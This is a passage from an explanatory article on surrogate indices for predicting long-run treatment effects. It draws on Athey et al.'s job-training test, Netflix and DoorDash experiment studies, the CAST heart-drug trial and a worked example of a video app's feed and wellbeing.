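- For surrogacy, analysts need an experiment that ran long enough to record the outcome. They predict the outcome from the surrogates, the earlier characteristics and the treatment. If the treatment still helps the prediction, surrogacy fails.
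- For comparability, they need the outcome in both datasets, and they check whether knowing the dataset helps the prediction.

Once a company has the late outcome, it no longer needs a surrogate for that experiment, but it can compare the surrogate-based prediction with that outcome to learn which surrogates to trust next time. A quicker but weaker check is to predict an intermediate outcome, such as the WHO-5 score after one month, and compare the prediction with the scores users actually report.

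There is also a second way to compute the estimate, which uses the surrogate score:

ρ(s, x) = P(W = 1 | S = s, X = x), in the experiment

The surrogate score is the probability that someone with given early measurements had the new feed. Analysts can use it to estimate the feed's effect from the real outcomes of people in the historical data, instead of predicting outcomes for people in the experiment. They average those outcomes, giving more weight to people whose measurements resemble the new-feed group's, then do the same for the old feed and subtract the second average from the first. The weights also correct for differences between the people in the two datasets. A third estimator combines the index with the weights. It gives the right answer if the models behind either one are correct, but it still needs all three assumptions.

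The score also determines how much a violation of surrogacy matters. If the other two assumptions hold:

true effect − estimate = average of [D × ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X)))]

*D* is the difference in outcome that remains between the groups among people with the same surrogates and characteristics, and ρ(X) is the chance of getting the new feed given *X* alone. If a treatment changes the surrogates greatly, ρ(S, X) is close to 0 or 1 for most people and the fraction is small. Feed changes are usually too subtle for that. In the invented example, with users split evenly and late-night use and satisfaction varying as before, the fraction averages about 0.99, so nearly all of any missed effect becomes error. If the team is confident that the missed effect is at most 0.02 SD in either direction, it can conclude that the true effect lies between −0.03 and +0.01 SD. Without such a limit,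 the team can't rule out any effect size unless the outcome has a fixed range.

### Predicting nine years from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients, where the long-run effects had been measured. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned people at several sites to the programme or a control group, then followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues treated Riverside as the experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls, and hid the long-run outcomes there. They treated 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the historical data, and hid who was in the programme. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

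The programme in Riverside raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The table compares two ways of predicting this effect. The simple forecast assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data | Simple forecast | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
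| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 36 (true effect: 6.4) | 6.4 points | 5.8 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The simple forecast does not account for this and is almost double the true effect after six quarters. The index is close because the historical data show how much early employment usually lasts. It is similarly accurate for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter against a true gain of $249. Athey and colleagues report that the index reduces standard errors by 35 per cent. The rounded standard errors for employment, 0.6 points for the index and 1.2 for the experiment, suggest a larger reduction.

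The surrogacy test finds a remaining effect of the programme with three or fewer quarters of surrogates, but not with six. Comparability fails at six quarters, because people in Riverside had slightly lower long-run employment than people elsewhere with the same early record. If that gap is the same for everyone, it does not bias the estimated effect, because it shifts the predictions for the treatment and control groups equally and cancels out when they are subtracted. The greater risk is that early employment adds more to long-run employment in one place than in another, which a test for an average gap can miss.

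This is a good result, but the method had two advantages here that it would lack when predicting a WHO-5 wellbeing score from clicks and viewing times. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average that they predict, and the surrogates include early values of the outcome. The estimate from three quarters was also a third too low, and a team without the true answer would not have known to wait for six. The estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. With surrogacy but without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points.

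Athey and colleagues accept that surrogacy is hard to defend in a single application. They propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results across several studies, so that later teams could reuse them. A wellbeing index would need many experiments that followed people's wellbeing for months, and few exist so far.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Later methods each drop or weaken one of the index's requirements, and each asks for something else in return.

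*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden common causes such as stress. Adjusting for one noisy measure of stress would remove only part of the distortion. Analysts can do better with two measures, provided the two are related only through stress. The first must also be unaffected by the feed and the surrogates, and the second must not help predict later wellbeing once stress, the surrogates and earlier characteristics are taken into account. The analysts then look for a formula that predicts the outcome from the first measure, the surrogates and the earlier characteristics. Its average prediction must match the average outcome at every value of the second measure. They apply this formula in the experiment and subtract as before.

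Hung and Chen tried this on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the participants in the original trial at random, so that comparability held by design, and used earnings and employment in the second and third years to predict weekly earnings in the fourth:

| Method | Estimated effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | $15.30 | 5.49 |
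| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | 3.70 |
| Index with the two extra measures as ordinary predictors | $7.30 | 3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 | 7.92 |

The standard index probably fails because training keeps people out of work for a while. Low early earnings can reflect either low ability or time spent in training, and the index does not distinguish between them. The two extra measures were a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was the person's mother tongue. Whether language affects later pay only through ability and early employment is debatable. The proximal estimate is also imprecise. Its 95 per cent interval, from about $1 to $32, includes the standard index's estimate. The method still assumes no direct effect, so it would not help with a feed that harms people in a way no surrogate captures.

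A different limitation concerns time. Job training ends, and the standard index predicts what happens afterwards, but a new feed stays in place. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that applying the standard index to a short test answers a different question: what would happen to users who had the new feed for a week and then went back to the old one? The difference can be large. Suppose that 80 per cent of a person's late-night use carries over from one week to the next, and that the new feed adds four minutes every week it is on:

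| Week | Extra late-night use if the new feed lasts one week | Extra late-night use if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 min | 4.0 min |
| 2 | 3.2 min | 7.2 min |
| 3 | 2.6 min | 9.8 min |
| 12 | 0.3 min | 18.6 min |

For each feed, the longitudinal method separately estimates how a person's measurements in one period predict those in the next. It then applies that relationship repeatedly, using each prediction to make the next, and predicts the outcome from the last set of surrogates. In two experiments on WeChat's search function, each with more than a million users, the method reduced bias by 59.8 per cent compared with simpler forecasts.

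Surrogacy now has to hold at every step, and the relationships have to stay the same over time. If the feed's appeal wears off after a month, the estimate in the table's last row is far too high. Wellbeing is harder still, because the method uses the experiment itself to estimate how the outcome responds. Search activity responds within days, but if mood responds only after two months of poor sleep, a two-week experiment will miss the response, and repeating the calculation won't recover it.

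Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, say that analysts rarely know whether surrogacy holds. Their method chooses among a cautious estimate that does not assume surrogacy, one or more estimates that do, and, optionally, weighted mixtures of the two kinds. For each candidate, it estimates the squared bias from the candidate's distance to the cautious estimate, after allowing for chance, and adds the variance. It picks the candidate with the lowest total.

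They applied the method to an HIV trial with 2,139 participants. The outcome was the CD4 (immune cell) count after 96 weeks, and the surrogate was the same count after 20 weeks. The cautious estimate was a gain of 62.08 cells per cubic millimetre, with a standard error of 9.21. Assuming surrogacy cut the standard error to 3.87 and the estimate to 31.49. The method combined the two estimates, giving the surrogacy-based one a weight of only 8 per cent, and produced 59.64. The surrogate missed about half of the treatment's effect even though it was an earlier measurement of the same quantity, and choosing the estimate with the smaller standard error would have given the wrong answer.

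The method is least reliable when the surrogacy assumption is moderately wrong. In simulations of that case, its confidence intervals missed the true effect too often with 1,000 people, but not with 20,000. The method also needs the late outcome for at least some participants. In the HIV trial, 63 per cent had a count at week 96. The video app would have to survey some of its test users after three months, so the method could give it a more precise answer about their wellbeing but wouldn't give it one sooner.

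## How well short-run signals have predicted long-run results on platforms

Athey and colleagues could check their index because researchers had followed people in Riverside for nine years. A platform can run the same kind of check on any past test that lasted long enough.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, did this for Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The 200 tests had 1,098 arms, meaning new versions that Netflix compared with the existing one. The long-run outcome was a daily measurement averaged over the first 63 days, and the surrogates were the first 14 daily values of that same measurement. Analysts call an early value of the metric they want to forecast an autosurrogate. The index was a linear regression:

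predicted 63-day average = b₀ + b₁ × (day 1) + … + b₁₄ × (day 14)

Zhang and colleagues estimated the coefficients in two ways, from the same members' behaviour before the test and from another test in the same product area. Either way, the predicted effects were neither too high nor too low on average.

They then assumed that Netflix launches a version if its effect is positive and statistically significant. Decisions based on 14 days of data matched decisions based on 63 days about 95 per cent of the time. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched using the index, 79 per cent also passed at two months (precision). Of the versions that passed at two months, Netflix would have launched 65 per cent using the index (recall). It would never have launched a version whose measured two-month effect was significantly negative.

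The 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because most new versions do not earn a launch by either method. If it refers to launch decisions, the three percentages together imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 versions:

| | Passes at 63 days | Does not pass at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes at 14 days** | 62 | 17 |
| **Does not pass at 14 days** | 34 | 887 |

A team that never launched anything would agree with the two-month decision about 90 per cent of the time. Precision and recall are more informative than the agreement rate because they leave out the 887 versions that both methods reject.

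The choice of outcome also makes the index look more accurate, because the first 14 days make up 22 per cent of the 63-day average. If a version adds one minute of viewing a day in those two weeks, it must reduce viewing by more than 0.29 minutes a day over the next seven weeks for the average effect to turn negative. The short-run and two-month estimates also come from the same members. If the group with the new version happens to contain more keen viewers, both estimates will be too high, and they will agree for a reason unrelated to the new version. However, the two-month estimates also contain chance error, so a few of the 17 apparent mistakes may have been good launches.

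Agreement on launch decisions is also weak evidence that an index estimates the size of effects accurately. Forecasts of a 0.5 per cent gain and a 5 per cent gain lead to the same launch, and an index that halved every effect would still get every sign right.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a recall of 65 per cent is good enough. Two-week tests would let Netflix run up to four times as many tests, and it would need only about 1.5 times as many (1 ÷ 0.65) to find the same number of improvements. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that gains add up. The argument is reasonable for improvements, since a company that misses one can find another. It doesn't work for harms, because if a short test misses one, every user gets the harmful version, and running more tests does not undo it.

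### What people who run these tests expect

An August 2026 workshop paper by Sigerson and colleagues records the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most did not consider sign reversals, where the short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs, a common problem. They thought published work exaggerates them because a reversal makes a better story. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. Google has also found that short-run effects usually have the same sign as long-run effects.

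The participants conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce. The few tests that companies run for a long time are also unusual, because companies tend to stop a test early when the effect is very large, in either direction, and to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Nobody knows what the stopped tests would have shown a year later.

The size of an effect changes between the short run and the long run much more often than its sign does. When Pinterest added badges to draw users back to its app, the number of daily users rose by 7 per cent at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent. Other effects grow over time. At Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook test of a partly chronological feed in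 which time spent was down 3 per cent after ten days and still falling when the test ended.

For ranking changes on social media, workshop participants put the half-life of the effect on daily users at around a month, meaning that half of the final effect has appeared by then. Google found that the effects of showing more or fewer advertisements follow a simple exponential curve. If ranking effects do too, then:

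share of the final effect visible after *t* days = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

| Length of test | Share of final effect visible |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 15% |
| 14 days | 28% |
| 30 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 88% |

A two-week test would get the sign of the effect right but underestimate its size by a factor of 3.6. A team could correct for this by multiplying its result by 3.6, but only if it knew that the effect would grow in this way. The same multiplier would make the forecast worse for a change like Pinterest's badges, which lost much of their effect over time.

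Participants also found that a single autosurrogate, such as the effect on daily use in the first week, is often hard to beat. They mostly judged this by whether it led to the right decision, which is an easier standard than predicting the size of the long-run effect. Autosurrogates do worse for rare events such as holiday bookings, for new products, and for measures with no short-run version, such as whether someone uses a service at least once a month. More elaborate indices also lose managers' trust when nobody can explain why they moved.

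### The reversals on record

Four tests that Sigerson and colleagues list concern what a service shows its users or sends them:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed quality terms from the ranking (its "minimal integrity holdout") | After one month, users were more active | After two years, they were less active |
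| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout |
| Bing made search results less relevant | Users put more effort into rewording searches | They gradually came back less often |

Meta's test of sending fewer notifications at first showed a trade-off, with users more satisfied but using Facebook less. According to Meta's *Notifications* (2023), the analysts had a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the test running for a year, and use gradually recovered. A team that decided after two weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications.

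All four changes affected quality or relevance, one of the areas where participants said reversals are more likely. A plausible reason is that users click on a misleading headline immediately but need many disappointing visits to conclude that the feed has become worse. The other areas were games that charge players so aggressively that they leave, and some pricing tests. At Airbnb, the number of days between booking and stay can distort a short pricing test enough to reverse the sign of the measured effect.

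Bing's case differs from the other three because two different measures moved in opposite directions. In the Facebook and YouTube tests, one kind of measure, the amount of use, changed direction over time. Cunningham and colleagues give an example similar to Bing's from 2012, when YouTube began to rank by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell, but retention rose in the long run. Microsoft's failure to find reversals is therefore reassuring about forecasting a metric from its own early values, but much less so about forecasting one thing from another, such as sleep or mood from viewing.

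### Historical data against experiments

Most workshop participants distrusted indices fitted to historical data, because traits such as having plenty of free time can raise both early and later use.

Over 21 months, researchers in the Pandora experiment compared the measured effects of advertising with estimates from a range of methods that used no random assignment. Some of these methods followed the same listeners over time, and others adjusted for many of their characteristics. Sigerson and colleagues report that these methods' estimates of long-term effects were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

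Even so, two organisations at the workshop had built indices from historical data and found that launch decisions based on them usually matched those based on the true long-run outcome. A biased index can still rank changes usefully. But most companies run so few long tests that they might not notice when such an index stops working. Participants therefore preferred to learn the relationship between short-run signals and long-run outcomes from past experiments whenever a company has enough of them.

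### Learning the relationship from past experiments

In this approach, each finished test counts as one observation. It has a short-run effect and a long-run effect, and analysts fit a line through many such pairs:

long-run effect = a + b × short-run effect

For a new test, they multiply the short-run effect by *b* and add *a*, which is usually close to zero.

The analysts, however, have only estimates of the effects. Suppose the video app runs 100 placebo tests, in which it divides users at random and gives both groups the same feed, so every true effect is zero. By chance, one group in each test will contain slightly more keen viewers, who watch more both in the first week and three months later. Some tests will therefore appear to raise both measures and others to lower both, and a line fitted to the 100 points will still slope upward. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.5 across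 users, and the analysts express both in standard deviations, the slope will be about 0.5.

Real tests mix this placebo slope with the true one. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, work out how. With *n* users per test, split equally, and a large number of tests, the fitted slope approaches:

(C + 4c/n) ÷ (V + 4v/n)

*V* is the variance of the true short-run effects across tests, and *C* is their covariance with the true long-run effects. Lowercase *v* and *c* are the corresponding variance and covariance across individual users. The size of each test therefore determines how much differences between users distort the slope.

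Bibaut and colleagues illustrate the danger with clickbait. People who click more may also buy more, yet a change that makes items more clickbaity can increase clicks and reduce purchases. Suppose the correlation across users is 0.5, the true slope across tests is −0.5, and the true effects on clicks have an SD of 0.01:

| Users per test | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | +0.41 |
| 40,000 | 0.00 |
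| 400,000 | −0.41 |
| 4,000,000 | −0.49 |

With 4,000 users per test, the company would wrongly conclude that clickbait increases sales. More tests of the same size would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Larger tests reduce the problem, but companies can often correct it without them. One method is to subtract the noise, since a platform with millions of users can estimate *v* and *c* accurately. In the row with 40,000 users, the covariance between the measured effects is 0 and the variance is 0.0002. Subtracting 0.00005 of noise from the covariance and 0.0001 from the variance leaves −0.00005 and 0.0001, and their ratio is the true slope of −0.5.

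Another method splits the users in each test at random into halves A and B. Both halves have the same true effect but different chance errors, so the errors cancel out on average in this ratio:

b = covariance(short-run effect in A, long-run effect in B) ÷ covariance(short-run effect in A, short-run effect in B)

Dividing by the ordinary variance of the effects in A would leave the slope too close to zero, because that variance still contains noise. The ratio is an instrumental-variable estimate. An instrument is something that changes the short-run measure but is unrelated to users' own traits, such as random assignment to a test. The jackknife, which Bibaut and colleagues also use, goes further and pairs each user's data with the effect estimated from everyone else in the test. Sigerson and colleagues report that Day and colleagues (2026) at Meta also use experiments as instruments, to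 build a model that predicts long-run changes in new tests.

The bias is substantial even on a very large platform. Bibaut and colleagues fitted the line to 96 comparisons from Netflix twice, with 1 million and with 15 million users per test. The slope was about 50 per cent steeper with the smaller samples. Subtracting the noise typically removed about 63 per cent of the bias in the covariance. Netflix later built a new short-run metric from such estimates. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix compared the gains from launch rules based on the old and new metrics across 123 past tests, then adopted the new metric and computed it for 257 tests.

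If changes also affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate, even a corrected slope captures only the part of the effect that goes through the surrogate. It does so only if the other effects are unrelated to the short-run ones across tests. The slope also applies only to changes similar to those tested. One workshop participant described how a team that found that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 might then send everyone a notification every seven days. This would raise activity on day 7 but remove the reason it predicted activity on day 60.

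### Choosing which past tests to learn from

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, try to account for the differences between tests. They used 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash, most of which tracked several metrics. To forecast a new test's effect on day 55, their method selects past results that followed a similar path in the first 20 days and fits the line only to those, typically about a quarter of the total.

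Their data also cast doubt on the standard assumptions. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relationships were linear, treatment effects and ordinary outcome levels would develop the same way over time, but they did not (p = 0.00002). In about 77 per cent of roughly 1,000 checks, the relationship between early and late effects differed significantly between the most similar past results and the rest.

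To imitate real use, Hartog and colleagues learned from the earliest 50 to 140 experiments and forecast the next 50. Their forecasts had smaller errors than those made by predicting each group's outcome and taking the difference. They had only group averages, so they could not compare their method with a surrogate index built from individual users' data. Their theory also assumes that every test is large enough to make chance differences between users negligible, the assumption that failed at Netflix. Because the early and late effects come from the same users, shared noise may make the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

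### Nine trials outside the technology industry

Platform studies cover weeks or months and mostly predict a measure from its own past. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a harder test using nine randomised trials in poorer countries. The trials followed participants for 5 to 20 years after treatments that included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. For each trial, Bernard and colleagues hid the later outcomes, predicted them from earlier surveys and compared the predicted treatment effect with the real one. They trained the surrogate index on the trial's own control group, which made the historical data about as comparable as possible.

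The index underestimated the effects. Across ten versions of the method, the average error was between −0.05 and −0.07 SD, while the average true effect was 0.105 SD, so the predictions were often about half the correct size. The underestimates were worst for larger effects. On average across the trials, a measured effect of 0.30 SD went with a prediction of about 0.09 SD, although chance error in the measurements explains some of that gap. The index's standard errors were about half as large as those in the real trials, which would have made its wrong predictions look reliable.

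A surrogate index that accurately predicted individual outcomes was no less biased in estimating treatment effects than one that predicted outcomes poorly. Height or family background may predict a person's income well, but neither helps estimate a treatment's effect on income if the treatment works through something else.

Bernard and colleagues suspect that the surveys missed some of the ways the treatments worked. Their other explanation is that the prediction models pulled everyone's forecast towards the average. This explanation is weaker, because even a perfect surrogate index varies less than the outcome it predicts.

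A better candidate is noise in the surrogates themselves. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, assume that a treatment changes something analysts cannot observe, such as a customer's satisfaction, and that clicks and session lengths are rough measures of it. With *k* equally good measures, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

kσ² ÷ (kσ² + σₑ²)

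Here σ² is the variance of the hidden quantity and σₑ² is the variance of the noise in each measure. If σₑ² is four times σ², one measure recovers 20 per cent of the effect, four recover 50 per cent and sixteen recover 80 per cent. This assumes that the errors are independent, but sixteen measures of in-app behaviour may all miss the same thing, such as how someone sleeps after closing the app.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This is cautious when deciding whether to fund a deworming programme, but risky for a platform looking for harm, because an index that shrinks effects towards zero makes a damaging change look less harmful than it is.

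### Why the agreement rates do not carry over to wellbeing

The platform evidence concerns use, retention and revenue. The standard problem at the workshop was to predict the number of daily users six months later from a week of clicks, likes and return visits. Netflix's 95 per cent figure measures how well two weeks of a daily metric substitute for two months of that metric, not how well viewing predicts mood, sleep or a sense of control.

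The closest equivalent for wellbeing would be to ask users about it early in a test and again months later. Among the nine trials, the psychotherapy trial in Pakistan measured depression, but its treatment was meant to change mood directly, whereas a new ranking usually isn't.

A platform could instead learn the relationship from its own experiments, but it would need many of them. Suppose the video app completes 100 three-month tests, each with 4,000 users who answer the WHO-5 at the end. That is slightly more than the number who answered the last survey in the ranking experiment by Stray and colleagues. Suppose also that the tests change first-week satisfaction by varying amounts, with an SD of 0.02, that the app measures these changes without error, and that the true slope is 0.3. The standard error of the slope would then be:

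√(4 ÷ 4,000) ÷ (√100 × 0.02) ≈ 0.16

The 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.61, so even with 400,000 answers, the team could not rule out that raising satisfaction in the first week has no effect on wellbeing three months later.

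## When a surrogate gives the wrong answer about wellbeing

A surrogate unrelated to wellbeing wastes a team's time, but one that gets the sign of an effect wrong can lead the team to launch a harmful change. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the worst case the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate is good for the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several formal criteria for validity. Cardiologists had encountered the problem in practice almost twenty years earlier.

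### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

Many people who survive a heart attack later have irregular extra heartbeats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) links these beats to an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, and the US regulator approved them for patients with dangerous or severe symptoms. Nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths, but more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. Mike Lauer recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many doctors thought a trial with a placebo group would be unethical because they saw the drugs as obviously effective.

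The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was the trial the sceptics wanted. Its doctors first gave patients the drugs to see whether any of them suppressed the extra beats, the surrogate outcome. By March 1989 a drug had done so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and the trial randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the risk of death at 2.5 times the placebo group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped giving both drugs.

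*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among patients on the drugs and 26 among those on placebo. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent, and the investigators could not explain how the drugs caused them. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so adding those events to a surrogate index would not have revealed the harm.

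### Sleepless people who scroll

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele distinguished three ways the paradox can arise. Something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, the treatment may affect the outcome without going through the surrogate, or the treatment may improve the surrogate in people whose outcome depends little on it. All three could happen with the invented video app. Its new feed raises satisfaction by 0.10 SD and adds four minutes of late-night use, and the surrogate index predicts that WHO-5 wellbeing scores will be 0.01 SD lower three months later.

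Sleeplessness is a likely common cause, because it lowers wellbeing and also leads people to pick up their phones. Suppose that a minute of late-night use itself costs only 0.002 SD, and that the rest of the historical coefficient of 0.01 SD reflects sleepless people scrolling. The predicted effect becomes:

0.10 × 0.30 − 4 × 0.002 = 0.03 − 0.008 = +0.022 SD

A team that trusted the original index would have rejected a feed that improves wellbeing.

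The satisfaction coefficient has a similar weakness, because cheerful people may rate videos more generously and also report higher wellbeing three months later. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such common causes make surrogate-based estimates of long-term effects too large. In an index that combines a benefit with a harm, both may be overestimated, so the total can be too high or too low.

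In the CAST trials, heart patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a risk of arrhythmic death about 40 per cent lower than those whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who saw that patients did better when the drug suppressed their extra beats could easily have credited the drug, but these patients also had stronger hearts on average.

### A harm that the surrogates miss

Suppose the new feed also leaves people agitated at bedtime, which lowers their wellbeing by 0.03 SD without changing either their satisfaction or their late-night use. Each row of this table keeps the changes made in the rows above it:

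| What is true | Through satisfaction | Through late-night use | Direct effect | Total effect on WHO-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The historical coefficients are correct | +0.030 SD | −0.040 SD | 0 | −0.010 SD |
| Late-night use costs only 0.002 SD a minute | +0.030 SD | −0.008 SD | 0 | +0.022 SD |
| The feed also does direct harm | +0.030 SD | −0.008 SD | −0.030 SD | −0.008 SD |
| Only a third of the satisfaction coefficient is causal | +0.010 SD | −0.008 SD | −0.030 SD | −0.028 SD |

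The third row is a surrogate paradox. The feed raises satisfaction and satisfaction improves wellbeing, but the feed still lowers wellbeing. Correcting the late-night coefficient does not help, because a team that did so would launch the feed.

In that row, the original index predicts −0.010 and the true effect is −0.008, but the prediction is this close only because two large errors cancel out. If the team followed users for three months to check the index, it would probably conclude that the index works. If the team's next feed had the same effects on satisfaction and late-night use but did not agitate anyone, the index would predict −0.010 again, but the true effect would be +0.022. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) makes the general point that an accurate prediction in one experiment does not imply accurate predictions in others.

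A surrogate is least reliable when direct harm grows with the benefit. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of cancer drugs. If a drug's risk of lethal side effects is unrelated to how well it shrinks tumours, drugs that shrink them more will still tend to extend life more, but if the risk rises in proportion to the benefit, better shrinkage may not extend life at all. The video app would have the same problem if the videos that people rate most highly were also the most agitating. A feed that raised satisfaction twice as much would do twice the direct harm, so choosing the feed with the highest ratings would not improve wellbeing.

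How well lower cholesterol predicted survival depended on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials in which early treatments lowered cholesterol by 10 per cent on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 per cent. Deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, so total deaths rose by 1 per cent. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total deaths by 30 per cent.

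### Improvement in the wrong people

A surrogate can also mislead when there is no common cause and no direct effect. Suppose late-night use harms only one user in ten, perhaps people who already sleep badly, and costs them 0.02 SD a minute. The average cost across all users is then 0.002 SD a minute. A different feed cuts late-night use by two minutes for most users but adds eight minutes for the sensitive tenth:

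| | Share of users | Change in late-night use | Effect of each extra minute | Effect on WHO-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 90% | −2 min | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive users | 10% | +8 min | −0.02 SD | −0.16 SD |
| Average | | −1 min | −0.002 SD | −0.016 SD |

Average late-night use falls by a minute, so an index with the correct average coefficient predicts a tiny gain of 0.002 SD. The true effect is eight times as large and in the opposite direction. In general:

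true average effect = (average change in surrogate × average effect of surrogate) + covariance of the two across users

An ordinary index leaves out the covariance, which is −0.018 SD here. If the app can identify users who sleep badly in advance, it can remove the error by estimating separate coefficients for them. Otherwise, the index does not detect the harm. A feed that learns what each person finds hard to stop watching could easily produce this pattern, because it would add the most viewing among people who have the most trouble stopping.

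### How large the error can be

Athey and colleagues derive a formula for each assumption that can fail. If surrogacy fails in a test of a subtle feed change, nearly all of the missed direct effect becomes error. If comparability fails instead:

true effect − estimate = average of [G × (ρ(S, X) − ρ(X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X)))]

*G* is the difference in average outcome between the experiment and the historical data among people with the same surrogates and earlier characteristics. As before, ρ is the chance of having had the new feed, given the quantities in brackets. When the only difference between the datasets is the slope for one surrogate, the formula reduces to:

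error = (slope in the experiment − slope in the historical data) × effect on the surrogate

If the app has started showing more distressing videos at night, each late-night minute might now lower wellbeing by 0.02 SD instead of 0.01. With four extra minutes, the error would be −0.01 × 4 = −0.04 SD.

If a feed barely changes the surrogates, a failure of comparability therefore adds little error to the estimate, but the feed can still do direct harm. Suppose the team is sure that neither kind of gap exceeds 0.02 SD for anyone. In the invented test of the new feed, a failure of comparability could then move the estimate by at most 0.004 SD, and a failure of surrogacy by almost 0.02 SD.

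A limit such as 0.02 is hard to justify. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) instead ask how different a new study would have to be from an old one for the treatment to do harm. They start with a study that measured the surrogate and the outcome in both groups. They then generate many altered versions of the relationship between the two, apply each version to the surrogates in the new study, and count how often the treatment is harmful.

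A simplified version for the video app might start from the estimate of +0.022 SD and let the coefficients vary around 0.30 for satisfaction (with an SD of 0.15) and −0.002 for late-night use (with an SD of 0.004). About 16 per cent of the resulting sets of coefficients then imply harm, and doubling both SDs raises the figure to 31 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much variation the analysts consider plausible, and the new experiment contains no information about that. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) starts from several completed studies instead of one, and applies its method to schizophrenia trials. To do the same, a platform would need several experiments that measured wellbeing months later.

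### When a team aims at the surrogate

Schools can raise test scores by drilling pupils for the test, which makes the scores a worse measure of what the pupils have learned. Athey and colleagues suggest using several tests to reduce this problem. If managers judge a feed team by a surrogate, the team faces a similar temptation to raise the surrogate without improving users' wellbeing.

The video app's team could cut late-night use by closing the app at midnight. For someone who used to watch for 20 minutes after midnight, the historical coefficient predicts a gain of 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 SD, more than three times the estimated benefit of leaving Facebook. But the person may open another app, as people who left Instagram did in the deactivation experiments, and sleep no better. Late-night use of the video app predicted wellbeing in the past partly because it reflected how long people stayed awake,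 which it no longer does once the app closes at midnight.

Choosing the best result from many tests causes a milder version of the problem, even if nobody tries to game the index. Suppose the true effects of candidate feeds vary around zero with an SD of 0.01, and the index's errors vary independently with an SD of 0.02. On average:

true effect = predicted effect × 0.01² ÷ (0.01² + 0.02²) = predicted effect × 0.2

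A feed with a predicted gain of 0.04 SD would improve wellbeing by only 0.008 SD on average. If predicted and actual gains both follow a bell curve, nearly one in five such feeds would reduce wellbeing. Teams tend to notice high predictions, many of which are high because the index is wrong. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the feed to raise the index tries far more options than a team can, so it has more chances to find these errors.

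Sigerson and colleagues record workshop participants' view that an index can become outdated as teams start to test different ideas, even if nobody games it.

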